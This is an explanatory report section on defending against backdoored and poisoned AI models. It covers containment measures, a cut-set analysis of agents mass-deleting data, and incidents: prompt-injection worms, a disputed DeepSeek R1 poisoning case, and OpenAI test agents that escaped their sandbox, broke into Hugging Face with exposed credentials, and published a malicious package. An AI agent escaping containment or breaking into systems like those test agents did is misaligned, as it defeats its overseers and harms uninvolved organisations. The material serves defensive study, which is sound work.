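No scan can rule out every backdoor, so anyone who runs a model also needs to limit what a hidden one could do. A model affects the world only through the text it produces and the tools that its harness connects to it. Matsuoka argues that this makes containment more dependable than detection. Whether an agent may send a file to a particular address is an ordinary security decision, which simple software can make the same way every time even if nobody can tell whether the model hides a malicious rule.

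The software that limits what a model can do has to run outside the model, because a backdoored model may not obey limits written only in its instructions. Matsuoka recommends a tool broker, a program between the model and its tools that treats every tool call as untrusted and carries it out only if a fixed list allows the operation, destination and amount of data. The broker has to cover every route to the tools, because a single forgotten script could let the model bypass it.

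### Permissions and sandboxes

Minimal permissions limit an agent to what its job requires. An agent that only summarises invoices can have permission to read them but not to delete them or open the payroll. A backdoor in its model can't make it do those things.

The drawback is that somebody has to work out in advance what each job requires, while agents are useful partly because they can handle tasks nobody planned for. Matsuoka describes a protective design called CaMeL, which stops untrusted material, such as a web page, from changing an agent's plan and controls where each piece of data may go. An agent using CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. Matsuoka doesn't give the rate for an unprotected agent, so the figure doesn't show how much usefulness was lost. CaMeL's guarantee also depends on correctly identifying which inputs to trust, which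 is a problem with a backdoored model because the trigger may be in the user's own request.

A sandbox protects the rest of the computer from whatever an agent does inside it. In the AgentWorm experiments, which Matsuoka also describes, researchers sent a single message to an agent running on OpenClaw, a widely available harness. The message could make the agent copy malicious instructions into its startup file, follow them after a restart and pass them to other agents. The attack succeeded 63% of the time overall, but never when a temporary sandbox kept the agent away from the real startup file. Written warnings to the model worked much less well. Even the most specific one only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%.

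These agents had no backdoor, but a sandbox would block the same file changes from a backdoored model. Getting people to use one is difficult. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and it was not turned on in any of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read.

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it from a backdoored agent running there. If the sandbox contains confidential files and has an internet connection, the agent can send the files out.

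### Outbound traffic

An organisation can prevent much of this theft by letting an agent contact only approved addresses. Matsuoka advises blocking arbitrary web addresses and email recipients, and stopping software from automatically loading links in the model's replies. Loading a link can send out data because the address can contain stolen text.

An assistant limited to approved sites can't research freely on the web. The limit fails if an outsider can read what the agent sends to an approved site, or if the model hides a secret in a report that staff later publish.

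Another option is to divide the work between two agents, one that can read confidential files but has no outside connection, and one that can search the web but has no access to the files. Anything that passes between them needs checking, or the first agent could give the second a secret to send out. Splitting the work this way makes the system harder to build and slows any task that needs both the files and the web.

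For the most sensitive work, Matsuoka recommends running a fixed version of a model on an isolated network, giving it only internal documents, and reviewing everything that leaves the network. He considers this safer than giving unrestricted access to a "trusted" model from any source.

### Human approval

An organisation can require a person to approve any action by an AI agent that could do serious harm, such as sending external messages, spending money or permanently deleting files. This can stop a malicious action that the agent's permissions would otherwise allow.

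Approving an agent's actions takes time, and reviewers who tire of it may stop reading what they approve. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing them all would take 100 minutes. Matsuoka recommends approval for high-impact actions but gives no figures on how often tired reviewers miss a bad one. Asking for approval less often should help, though it means deciding in advance which actions are dangerous. Even an alert reviewer may not recognise stolen data if the agent has encoded it, as the Back-Reveal agent did.

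### Users' data, backups and provenance

Keeping users' data separate limits how many people a backdoor can harm. A provider can check a model's structure for leaks between requests, or avoid putting different customers' requests in the same batch, although that uses its hardware less efficiently. Agents that share a stored memory need separation too, because one poisoned record could affect everyone who uses that memory. Separation does not stop a model from misusing the data of the person it is serving.

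Backups limit the harm from deletion if the agent's credentials don't let it access them or shorten how long the organisation keeps them. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administrators. Restoring a backup loses any work done since the copy was made, and it can't make stolen data secret again.

A backup can also restart the attack if it contains a poisoned memory or startup file. Matsuoka therefore advises organisations to first cancel the agents' credentials, cut their outside connections and stop them from synchronising with one another. Staff can then rebuild the memory, plugins and settings from clean sources and reconnect the agents gradually.

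Provenance records help an organisation spot a swapped model, but they need to cover more than the weights. Matsuoka proposes recording the exact version of the model and everything around it, including plugins, tool descriptions and approved memory, and treating any change as a new release. Banerjee and Aarne want similar records for training data, showing where and when developers collected each web page, which model generated each synthetic example, and how the developers later changed the data. But a dataset with complete records can still be poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that many of their proposed security measures would slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

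### The same model in three deployments

Suppose a city council unknowingly uses the same backdoored model in three systems. The trigger is a building contractor's name. Whenever the name appears, the model tries to slant its advice in the contractor's favour, send the contractor its rivals' confidential bids, and delete records of the contractor's past failures.

The first system is an isolated chat service with no tools. The model can't send or delete anything. It can still give a planner a plausible but misleading account of why the contractor's price is fair.

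The second is an assistant that reads documents and can access the internet. It can look up a rival's bid and hide the price in a web request to the contractor's server. Restricting the assistant to approved addresses would prevent this. Backups would not help, because the council still has the bid. Human approval would help only if the reviewer noticed the hidden price.

The third is an agent that uses administrator credentials to maintain the council's computers. It can delete the records, and also the backups if the same credentials work there. It may also be able to change the firewall and remove the restriction on outside addresses. The council therefore needs to limit what the agent's credentials allow and put the firewall and backups under someone else's control.

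| Deployment | Slanted advice | Theft of bids | Deletion of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated chat | Possible | Only if staff paste in a bid and pass on the model's text | Not possible |
| Document assistant with internet access | Possible | Possible unless the council restricts outside addresses | Not possible if access is read-only |
| Agent with administrator credentials | Possible | Possible unless the council restricts outside addresses and the agent can't change the restriction | Possible unless the council limits its credentials; separate backups allow recovery |

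No containment measure changes the slanted advice, because advice is what the council wants from the model. Requiring a person to approve the final decision doesn't help much if that person relies on the same advice.

Somebody has to check the advice itself, for example by comparing the contractor's price with prices for similar projects. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work. This could expose a backdoor that only one model has, but models trained on the same poisoned web pages might share it. Models without backdoors also disagree, so a disagreement would be a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

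### Matsuoka's cut sets

An organisation with many connected agents has to block several routes to the same harm. Matsuoka analyses an extreme case in which a hidden rule makes agents throughout an organisation delete everything they can, and the organisation can't recover in time. He calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders.

Six conditions have to hold on every route. A harmful rule must exist, survive until it is needed and meet its trigger. The agents must have the authority to act and something important within reach, and recovery must fail. Matsuoka calls these six conditions together C. The rule must also affect many agents, which can happen in three ways:

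(C and Rᵢ and Rₜ) or (C and Rₛ and Rₜ) or (C and Rₚ)

Rᵢ means a widely used model or plugin already contains the rule. Rₛ means an attacker plants it in many agents later, perhaps through a shared memory. In both cases, the trigger must then reach many agents (Rₜ). Rₚ means the attack spreads from agent to agent, like a computer worm.

A cut set is a group of conditions that, if all of them are removed, blocks every route. A minimal cut set contains nothing unnecessary. Matsuoka finds these:

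- any one of the six conditions in C
- Rₜ and Rₚ
- Rᵢ, Rₛ and Rₚ

If a company could reliably reject every backdoored model and plugin before installing it, this would remove Rᵢ, but an attacker could still plant the rule in the agents' shared memory. Also keeping trigger messages from reaching the agents would block that route, but a worm could still spread. Stopping agents from infecting one another would close this last route. The last two measures remove Rₜ and Rₚ, and together they would be enough even if the company never checked the models.

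A worm can be stopped without perfect isolation. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two groups of agents, one well connected and the other more isolated. Each infected agent in the connected group infects an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects an average of 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. Neither group could sustain the worm alone, but together they make it grow by about 9% per generation. Matsuoka then assumes that stricter limits on messages and faster removal of infected agents lower these numbers, and the worm shrinks by about 62% per generation.

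Some of the cut sets are much easier to achieve than others. A company could in theory prevent the disaster by proving that none of its agents contains a harmful rule, but nobody can do that reliably. Using controls outside the model to block mass deletion, or keeping backups that no agent can reach, is ordinary security work. Matsuoka's result assumes that such controls have no gaps.

The cut sets also apply only to this harm. Protected backups can prevent a permanent loss of data, but they don't prevent theft. Matsuoka says an attacker needs five things to commit theft, and removing any one of them, such as the agent's access to the secret or its route out, would be enough to prevent it.

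### RAND's security levels

Organisations that build models can also make tampering harder. The best-known scale for their security comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. RAND defined five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. The resources in the table for the top three levels come from Banerjee and Aarne's summary of the scale.

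| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, with sensitive access logged |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders, with about 10 professionals and up to $1 million | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
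| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and nearly $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in production use |

The experts largely agreed on the lowest two security levels (SL1 and SL2) but not on the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

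The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rename its levels WSL1 to WSL5 in another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and add a parallel scale for protecting developers' technical know-how. They think most leading developers may already follow many of the practices required at the lower levels of the new scale. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, the top level of the original scale, and AI may automate AI research before they reach it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach SL5.

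Some developers may also fall short of much lower security levels. In *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A developer that did this would not meet even SL2, though a passing remark is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

RAND designed the levels to prevent theft, and explicitly left tampering and data poisoning out of the report. Some of the measures would help against both theft and tampering, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights. Others depend on the size of the weights. A leading model can take up terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can make stealing it very slow. That limit would not stop the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment, which would be incoming data and take up only about two megabytes.

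### A framework for integrity

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has been neglected compared with availability and confidentiality, the other two traditional aims of security. Companies have a strong reason to protect availability, because they lose money when a service stops working. RAND's report gives them a framework for protecting confidentiality, at least for weights. Tampering could also damage a company's reputation, but Banerjee and Aarne say no equivalent framework for integrity sets out the threats, defines security levels or gives developers concrete guidance.

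They want NIST to develop voluntary standards that cover integrity and confidentiality together, based on the attackers in RAND's top three levels. The standards would include shared approvals, regular hash checks, tracking the origin of data, monitoring for insider threats, and proving to users which model and system prompt they are using.

Their other proposals also rely on the US government:

- **Test attacks on developers.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while specialist companies tried to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
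- **A centre for sharing information about threats.** Developers and security agencies would warn each other about attacks, including data poisoning. Developers would need legal protection, because competition law might otherwise discourage them from sharing such information.
- **New research programmes.** These would cover detecting tampered models, securing the systems that train and run them, and using untrusted models safely.

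The test attacks would leave an important gap, because Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test the poisoning of pretraining data. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, and a realistic test could ruin a very expensive model. Their proposals also cover only the most advanced models, which leaves out most of the modified copies on public hubs.

RAND's scale may also be poorly suited to integrity, because an attacker's budget is a weaker indicator of the danger than it is for theft. Stealing well-guarded weights takes skill and access, but almost anyone can post poisoned text on the web. A developer with SL5 protection for its weights could still train on that text.

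Official guidance covers parts of the problem. NIST's taxonomy defines backdoor poisoning and related attacks but doesn't set security levels. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, includes two-person approval for sensitive operations and software checks using hashes or signatures. These controls protect a model's files but don't reveal learned backdoors. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against the poisoning of training data and pretrained components, but it doesn't match those measures to different attackers as RAND's levels do.

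*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts SP 800-53 to AI and includes integrity among its aims. It is an early draft from a nonprofit group, not official guidance. It would require developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until software had screened it for poisoning and other attacks. People would review the data that the software flagged, or a sample of it if there was too much to check. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best current screening methods can't stop sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether research will produce better ones in time.

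## What has happened in deployed systems, and how much harm is likely?

Researchers built almost every backdoor described so far, and they tested most of them on systems of their own. Outsiders have got at deployed AI systems too, but through borrowed accounts, stolen credentials and contaminated software packages. Matsuoka reviewed the public record up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. (Researchers have published tampered models as demonstrations, as Mithril Security did in 2023.)

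### Grading the evidence

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks from A to D, so that nobody mistakes a laboratory result for an incident.

| Level | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: laboratory demonstration | Researchers build an attack and measure how well it works | *Sleeper Agents*, Back-Reveal, AgentWorm |
| B: observation in a released system | An unmodified product or public file shows a security weakness, without proof of malice or widespread harm | EchoLeak, ShadowLeak |
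| C: confirmed incident | A malicious file turns up in real use, or somebody exposes real users' data or breaks into a real system | Amazon's coding extension, malicious agent skills, the Hugging Face intrusion |
| D: conjecture | Somebody asserts an ability or a motive without an observation that others can check | A claim that a company backdoored its own model, with no test to support it |

EchoLeak was a flaw in a Microsoft service that could have let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending an email. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it. Matsuoka knows of no case in which anyone used it against customers.

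Ordinary weaknesses in a released model can also look like sabotage. NIST's AI centre tested how agents react to malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. An agent built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant tests, compared with 27% for OpenAI's gpt-oss and an average of 4% across several GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents. Matsuoka reads these numbers as a measure of how easily outsiders can mislead each agent, and they are not evidence that a developer planted anything.

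The July 2025 incident with Amazon's coding extension was a near miss. An attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add an instruction to the extension, telling the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon's build system then included the instruction in an official release. The instruction never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error. Agent "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks, provide another level C example. Researchers screened 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. A single actor was responsible for more than half of those.

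The evidence for a whole attack can be weak even when the evidence for each step is strong. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that a backdoored agent can steal data, and criminals have spread malicious packages to large numbers of companies. Together, these make it plausible that a backdoored agent could steal data from many companies. But nobody has observed such an attack, and under Matsuoka's rule a complete attack reaches level C only when somebody has observed it.

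### Using a restricted model without permission

Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

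A handful of people were using Anthropic's Mythos model without authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source, who said the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

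According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group reportedly reached the model by combining one member's access as an Anthropic contractor with a guess about where it was, based on Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier taken details of those practices from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), described the breach as a basic supply-chain problem that only looked specific to AI.

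Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The live demonstration makes it likely that the group had access. The anonymous account is the source for how they got in and for the assurance that they did not use the model for cyberattacks. One security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so, but this is conjecture.

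The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. This makes the harm easier to limit, because Anthropic can shut off an account but could not recall a stolen copy of the weights.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

A competitor can also acquire a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

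| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, coordinating tools |

The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

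Anthropic can see the accounts and their prompts directly, but it inferred who was behind them from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The company says it has high confidence in this inference, but it published no logs that outsiders could check. Fortune (2026) treated the claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three developers had responded publicly by the time it published. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, which lends some support to the general pattern but not to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it cites the campaigns in its post to argue for export controls on chips.

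If the allegations are true, these campaigns are the largest known case of unauthorised use discussed here, and they needed no trigger, insider or stolen weights. Anthropic warns that the copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's post includes no tests of those models, but the worry is reasonable because a developer who wants Claude's coding ability doesn't need to copy its refusals.

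### Miasma and the valid signatures

Miasma was a software worm, a program that spreads from one computer or package to others. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) found it in 32 packages that Red Hat publishes on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The attackers had compromised the automated system that builds and publishes the packages. That system signed more than 90 malicious versions as usual, so they had genuine provenance signatures showing that they came from Red Hat's pipeline. Snyk, a security company, concluded that checking provenance is necessary but not sufficient.

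Once a developer installed an affected package, Miasma collected passwords and access keys for code repositories and cloud services. It used them to publish infected versions of other packages, this time with forged provenance records. It also checked whether stolen Anthropic keys worked. A working key would let a thief use Claude at the victim's expense.

GitGuardian reports that Miasma kept spreading across npm until 5 June. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* says that it also reached Microsoft's code, which led to 73 repositories being disabled, and that it endangered developers who opened an affected repository in an AI coding tool. Its code reappeared in July in packages from another project, AsyncAPI. Microsoft (2026) found that it started as soon as a program loaded the package, so blocking installation scripts, a common precaution, would not have stopped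 it.

Stolen credentials could also have let the attackers overwrite a model's weights, but Microsoft's list of items affected by the Red Hat attack contains only software packages.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face distributes many of the open-weight models that people download, so an intruder there might be able to replace a popular model with a backdoored copy. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July 2026, reported that AI agents had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

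OpenAI says in its technical report that it had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The agents ran in a sandbox meant to keep them off the public internet, but on 8 July they began to get out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online.

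Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials and further flaws to break in. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one computer cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Matsuoka, the agents took about 17,600 actions in total, with no human directing the individual steps.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before the agents found another way out. It did not detect the later activity until 19 July.

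Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. Matsuoka adds that the agents gained write access to some of the company's source code and tried to use it to reach the build system, where security policies stopped them. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and some search records. Neither Hugging Face's investigation nor Microsoft's account of Miasma reports any altered model weights.

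Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding like "no unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean that nobody could have shipped one. According to OpenAI's report, one agent found 14 users' credentials and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face. An intruder who wanted to spread backdoored models could presumably have started with whatever those users had published.

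The agents caused this damage without a hidden rule. After OpenAI lost control of its test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. One model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real computers during the hour or so it was available.

### Did somebody backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity "are already occurring in the wild". Their example is DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from 2025. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. If the evidence holds up, this would be an important exception to Matsuoka's finding.

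Banerjee and Aarne rely on *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). It reports that R1 dropped its refusals when given a prompt that told it to research Pliny's work on freeing AI models from their restrictions, then do the same to itself. Pliny had already published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 had learned these jailbreaks during training, and state that the prompt did not need an internet connection.

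They don't show how they ruled out a connection. The post doesn't describe testing the model on an isolated computer, comparing results with and without web search, or examining DeepSeek's training data. They rely on a prediction from July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits that prediction, but it would fit equally well if the model had looked up the text when asked.

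A similar case makes retrieval a serious possibility. Around the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. According to Pliny, quoted in The Stack, the model's search tool had fetched instructions that Pliny put online months earlier. Some observers also called this training-data poisoning, but it is prompt injection. The case doesn't prove that R1 used a search tool too, but it does mean that a successful prompt can't show whether poisoned training data or retrieval was responsible.

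Showing that R1 was trained on Pliny's jailbreaks would also not be enough to establish a backdoor. A model trained on a lot of text about jailbroken models may be able to imitate one when asked, just as it can imitate other characters. That would be a side effect of training on ordinary web text, and would count as a backdoor only if somebody had published the text in order to create a trigger.

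Researchers could learn more by running R1's public weights on an offline computer, first with the original prompt and then with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If only the real name removed the refusals, the model must have learned something about Pliny in training. Until somebody reports such a test, the episode is a level B observation that a released model misbehaved, and the claim that poisoned training caused it remains at level D.

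### Why has nobody confirmed a case?

Attackers may have had little reason to use learned backdoors so far. Or they may have used them without anyone noticing.

Microsoft's experience offers some support for the first explanation. Zeng and colleagues tested their neuron-editing method, Lazarus, on three open-weight models from Alibaba, Nvidia and Google with between 8 and 31 billion parameters. Kobie reported that Microsoft, which investigates a great many intrusions, had not seen attackers use it. But the paper appeared only in November 2026, so attackers have had little time to copy the method. A victim might also see only that an agent had run a strange command, which an investigator could easily blame on prompt injection.

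The same problem affects the wider record, because researchers have tested their detection tools mostly on models they tampered with themselves. The lack of confirmed cases therefore suggests that successful attacks with obvious consequences are rare, but it is much weaker evidence that untriggered backdoors are rare.

### Who is exposed?

Software developers are probably the most exposed group at present. Their computers hold keys to code and cloud services, they install packages from strangers every day, and many of them give agents access to all of this. Snyk similarly argues that download counts for Miasma understate the exposure, because most installations took place on developers' machines and build systems, which hold many valuable credentials.

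Organisations that run modified open-weight models are exposed to learned backdoors in particular, but some have good reasons to use open weights. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems, it first tried commercial models. They refused to analyse the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It advises others to vet such a model before an emergency.

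Compromised AI systems can also harm people who never chose to use one. These people may use a program that a compromised agent helped to write, or depend on an official who consults a biased model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

### When the same model fails everywhere

A backdoor in a popular model could cause many failures at once. Suppose that 1,000 companies use agents, and that each has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will suffer one, and more than 30 almost certainly won't. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it has a backdoor that somebody triggers everywhere. The expected number of failures is still

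1,000 × 0.01 = 10

but the likely outcomes are completely different. There is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies fail together. Specialists who could rescue ten companies could not rescue a thousand, and the companies could not turn to one another for help.

Harm can already spread quickly through a widely used component. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a software package worm from November 2025, infected 796 packages that together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. If its attempts to spread and send out data failed, it could destroy files in the user's home folder. The worm involved no AI model, but popular model checkpoints reach their users in much the same way.

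Some real deployments would fail less completely than the one in the example, because the same backdoor can do little in a chat window but a great deal with administrator credentials. Discovering the backdoor would not end the danger. Matsuoka observes that the trigger works on every affected copy, so once it leaks, other attackers can use it too. The developer can withdraw the model, but compressed or fine-tuned versions and offline copies may stay in use for years.

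### What would make an attack worth its cost?

An attacker's expected gain from a modified model is roughly

N × s × v

where N is the number of installations, s is the share in which every step of the attack works, and v is the value of each success. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people download the model. One in ten connects it to valuable data, one in five of those leaves a route for sending the data out, and one in four of the remaining users ever supplies the trigger. That leaves

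2,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10 victims

Making the model is seldom the main expense. A puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street suggests that attackers could afford to backdoor even very large models. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of processor time planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $13,000 per model, or $1,300 for each of the ten victims. Persuading 2,000 people to install the model is harder.

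An attacker who only wants passwords is better off using ordinary malware than a backdoored model. Miasma stole credentials as soon as a developer installed a package, whereas a backdoor has to wait for its trigger and needs a harness that gives the model enough access. A learned backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who can wait and wants something malware can't easily provide, such as slanted advice or code flaws that look like accidental mistakes. Intelligence agencies fit this description better than most criminals.

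### The case for urgency

Banerjee and Aarne imagine such an attack in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI developer, learn how it filters training data, and fill public repositories with poisoned data that passes the filters. A coding agent trained on this data adds subtle flaws when it recognises American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code. The developer discovers the backdoor nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which software is safe.

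The scenario is conjecture, but its argument about incentives is sound. A spy agency now has to attack programs one at a time, but compromising a few popular agents could give it a way into all of them. Reliance on these agents is growing fast. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from major technology companies that AI was writing 25% to 30% of their new code, and the creator of Claude Code said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers. The Hugging Face intrusion makes this seem less far-fetched, although those agents were looking for test answers and not trying to corrupt models.

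The attacker in the scenario would still have to choose how many flaws the agent adds. If it adds many, somebody may notice that its code is unusually bad, but if it adds few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, the attacker has to find them, often in private code that outsiders can't read. With millions of programmers using the agent, even a low rate of flaws could produce plenty of openings, though exploiting them would take much more work than planting them.

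### The case for the defenders

Matsuoka thinks these attacks should not be dismissed as too difficult, but he is more optimistic about defence. Stealing data through an agent requires every step of the attack to succeed, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. In the example with ten victims, there would have been none if every user had closed the route for sending data out, even without knowing that a backdoor existed. The attacker also usually has to plant the backdoor without knowing what permissions the agent will have or who will be watching it.

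At Hugging Face, the agents found new routes whenever one closed, but an ordinary execution policy kept them out of the build system, through which they might have reached the company's users.

These advantages depend on someone having put the controls in place. Amazon's users escaped harm because the attacker made a typing error, and OpenAI's sandbox had a way out that its designers had not foreseen. Blocking one step of an attack also doesn't protect against slanted advice or flawed code, the harms for which the case for urgency is strongest.

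Over the next few years, stolen credentials and misused accounts are likely to cause more harm than learned backdoors, because they take less effort and attackers already use them successfully. A backdoor in a leading coding model is much less likely in any one year, but it could do more damage than all the incidents described here. Nobody has the data to estimate its probability reliably. The risk will rise if organisations give agents wider permissions faster than they add independent checks, even if planting a backdoor becomes no easier.
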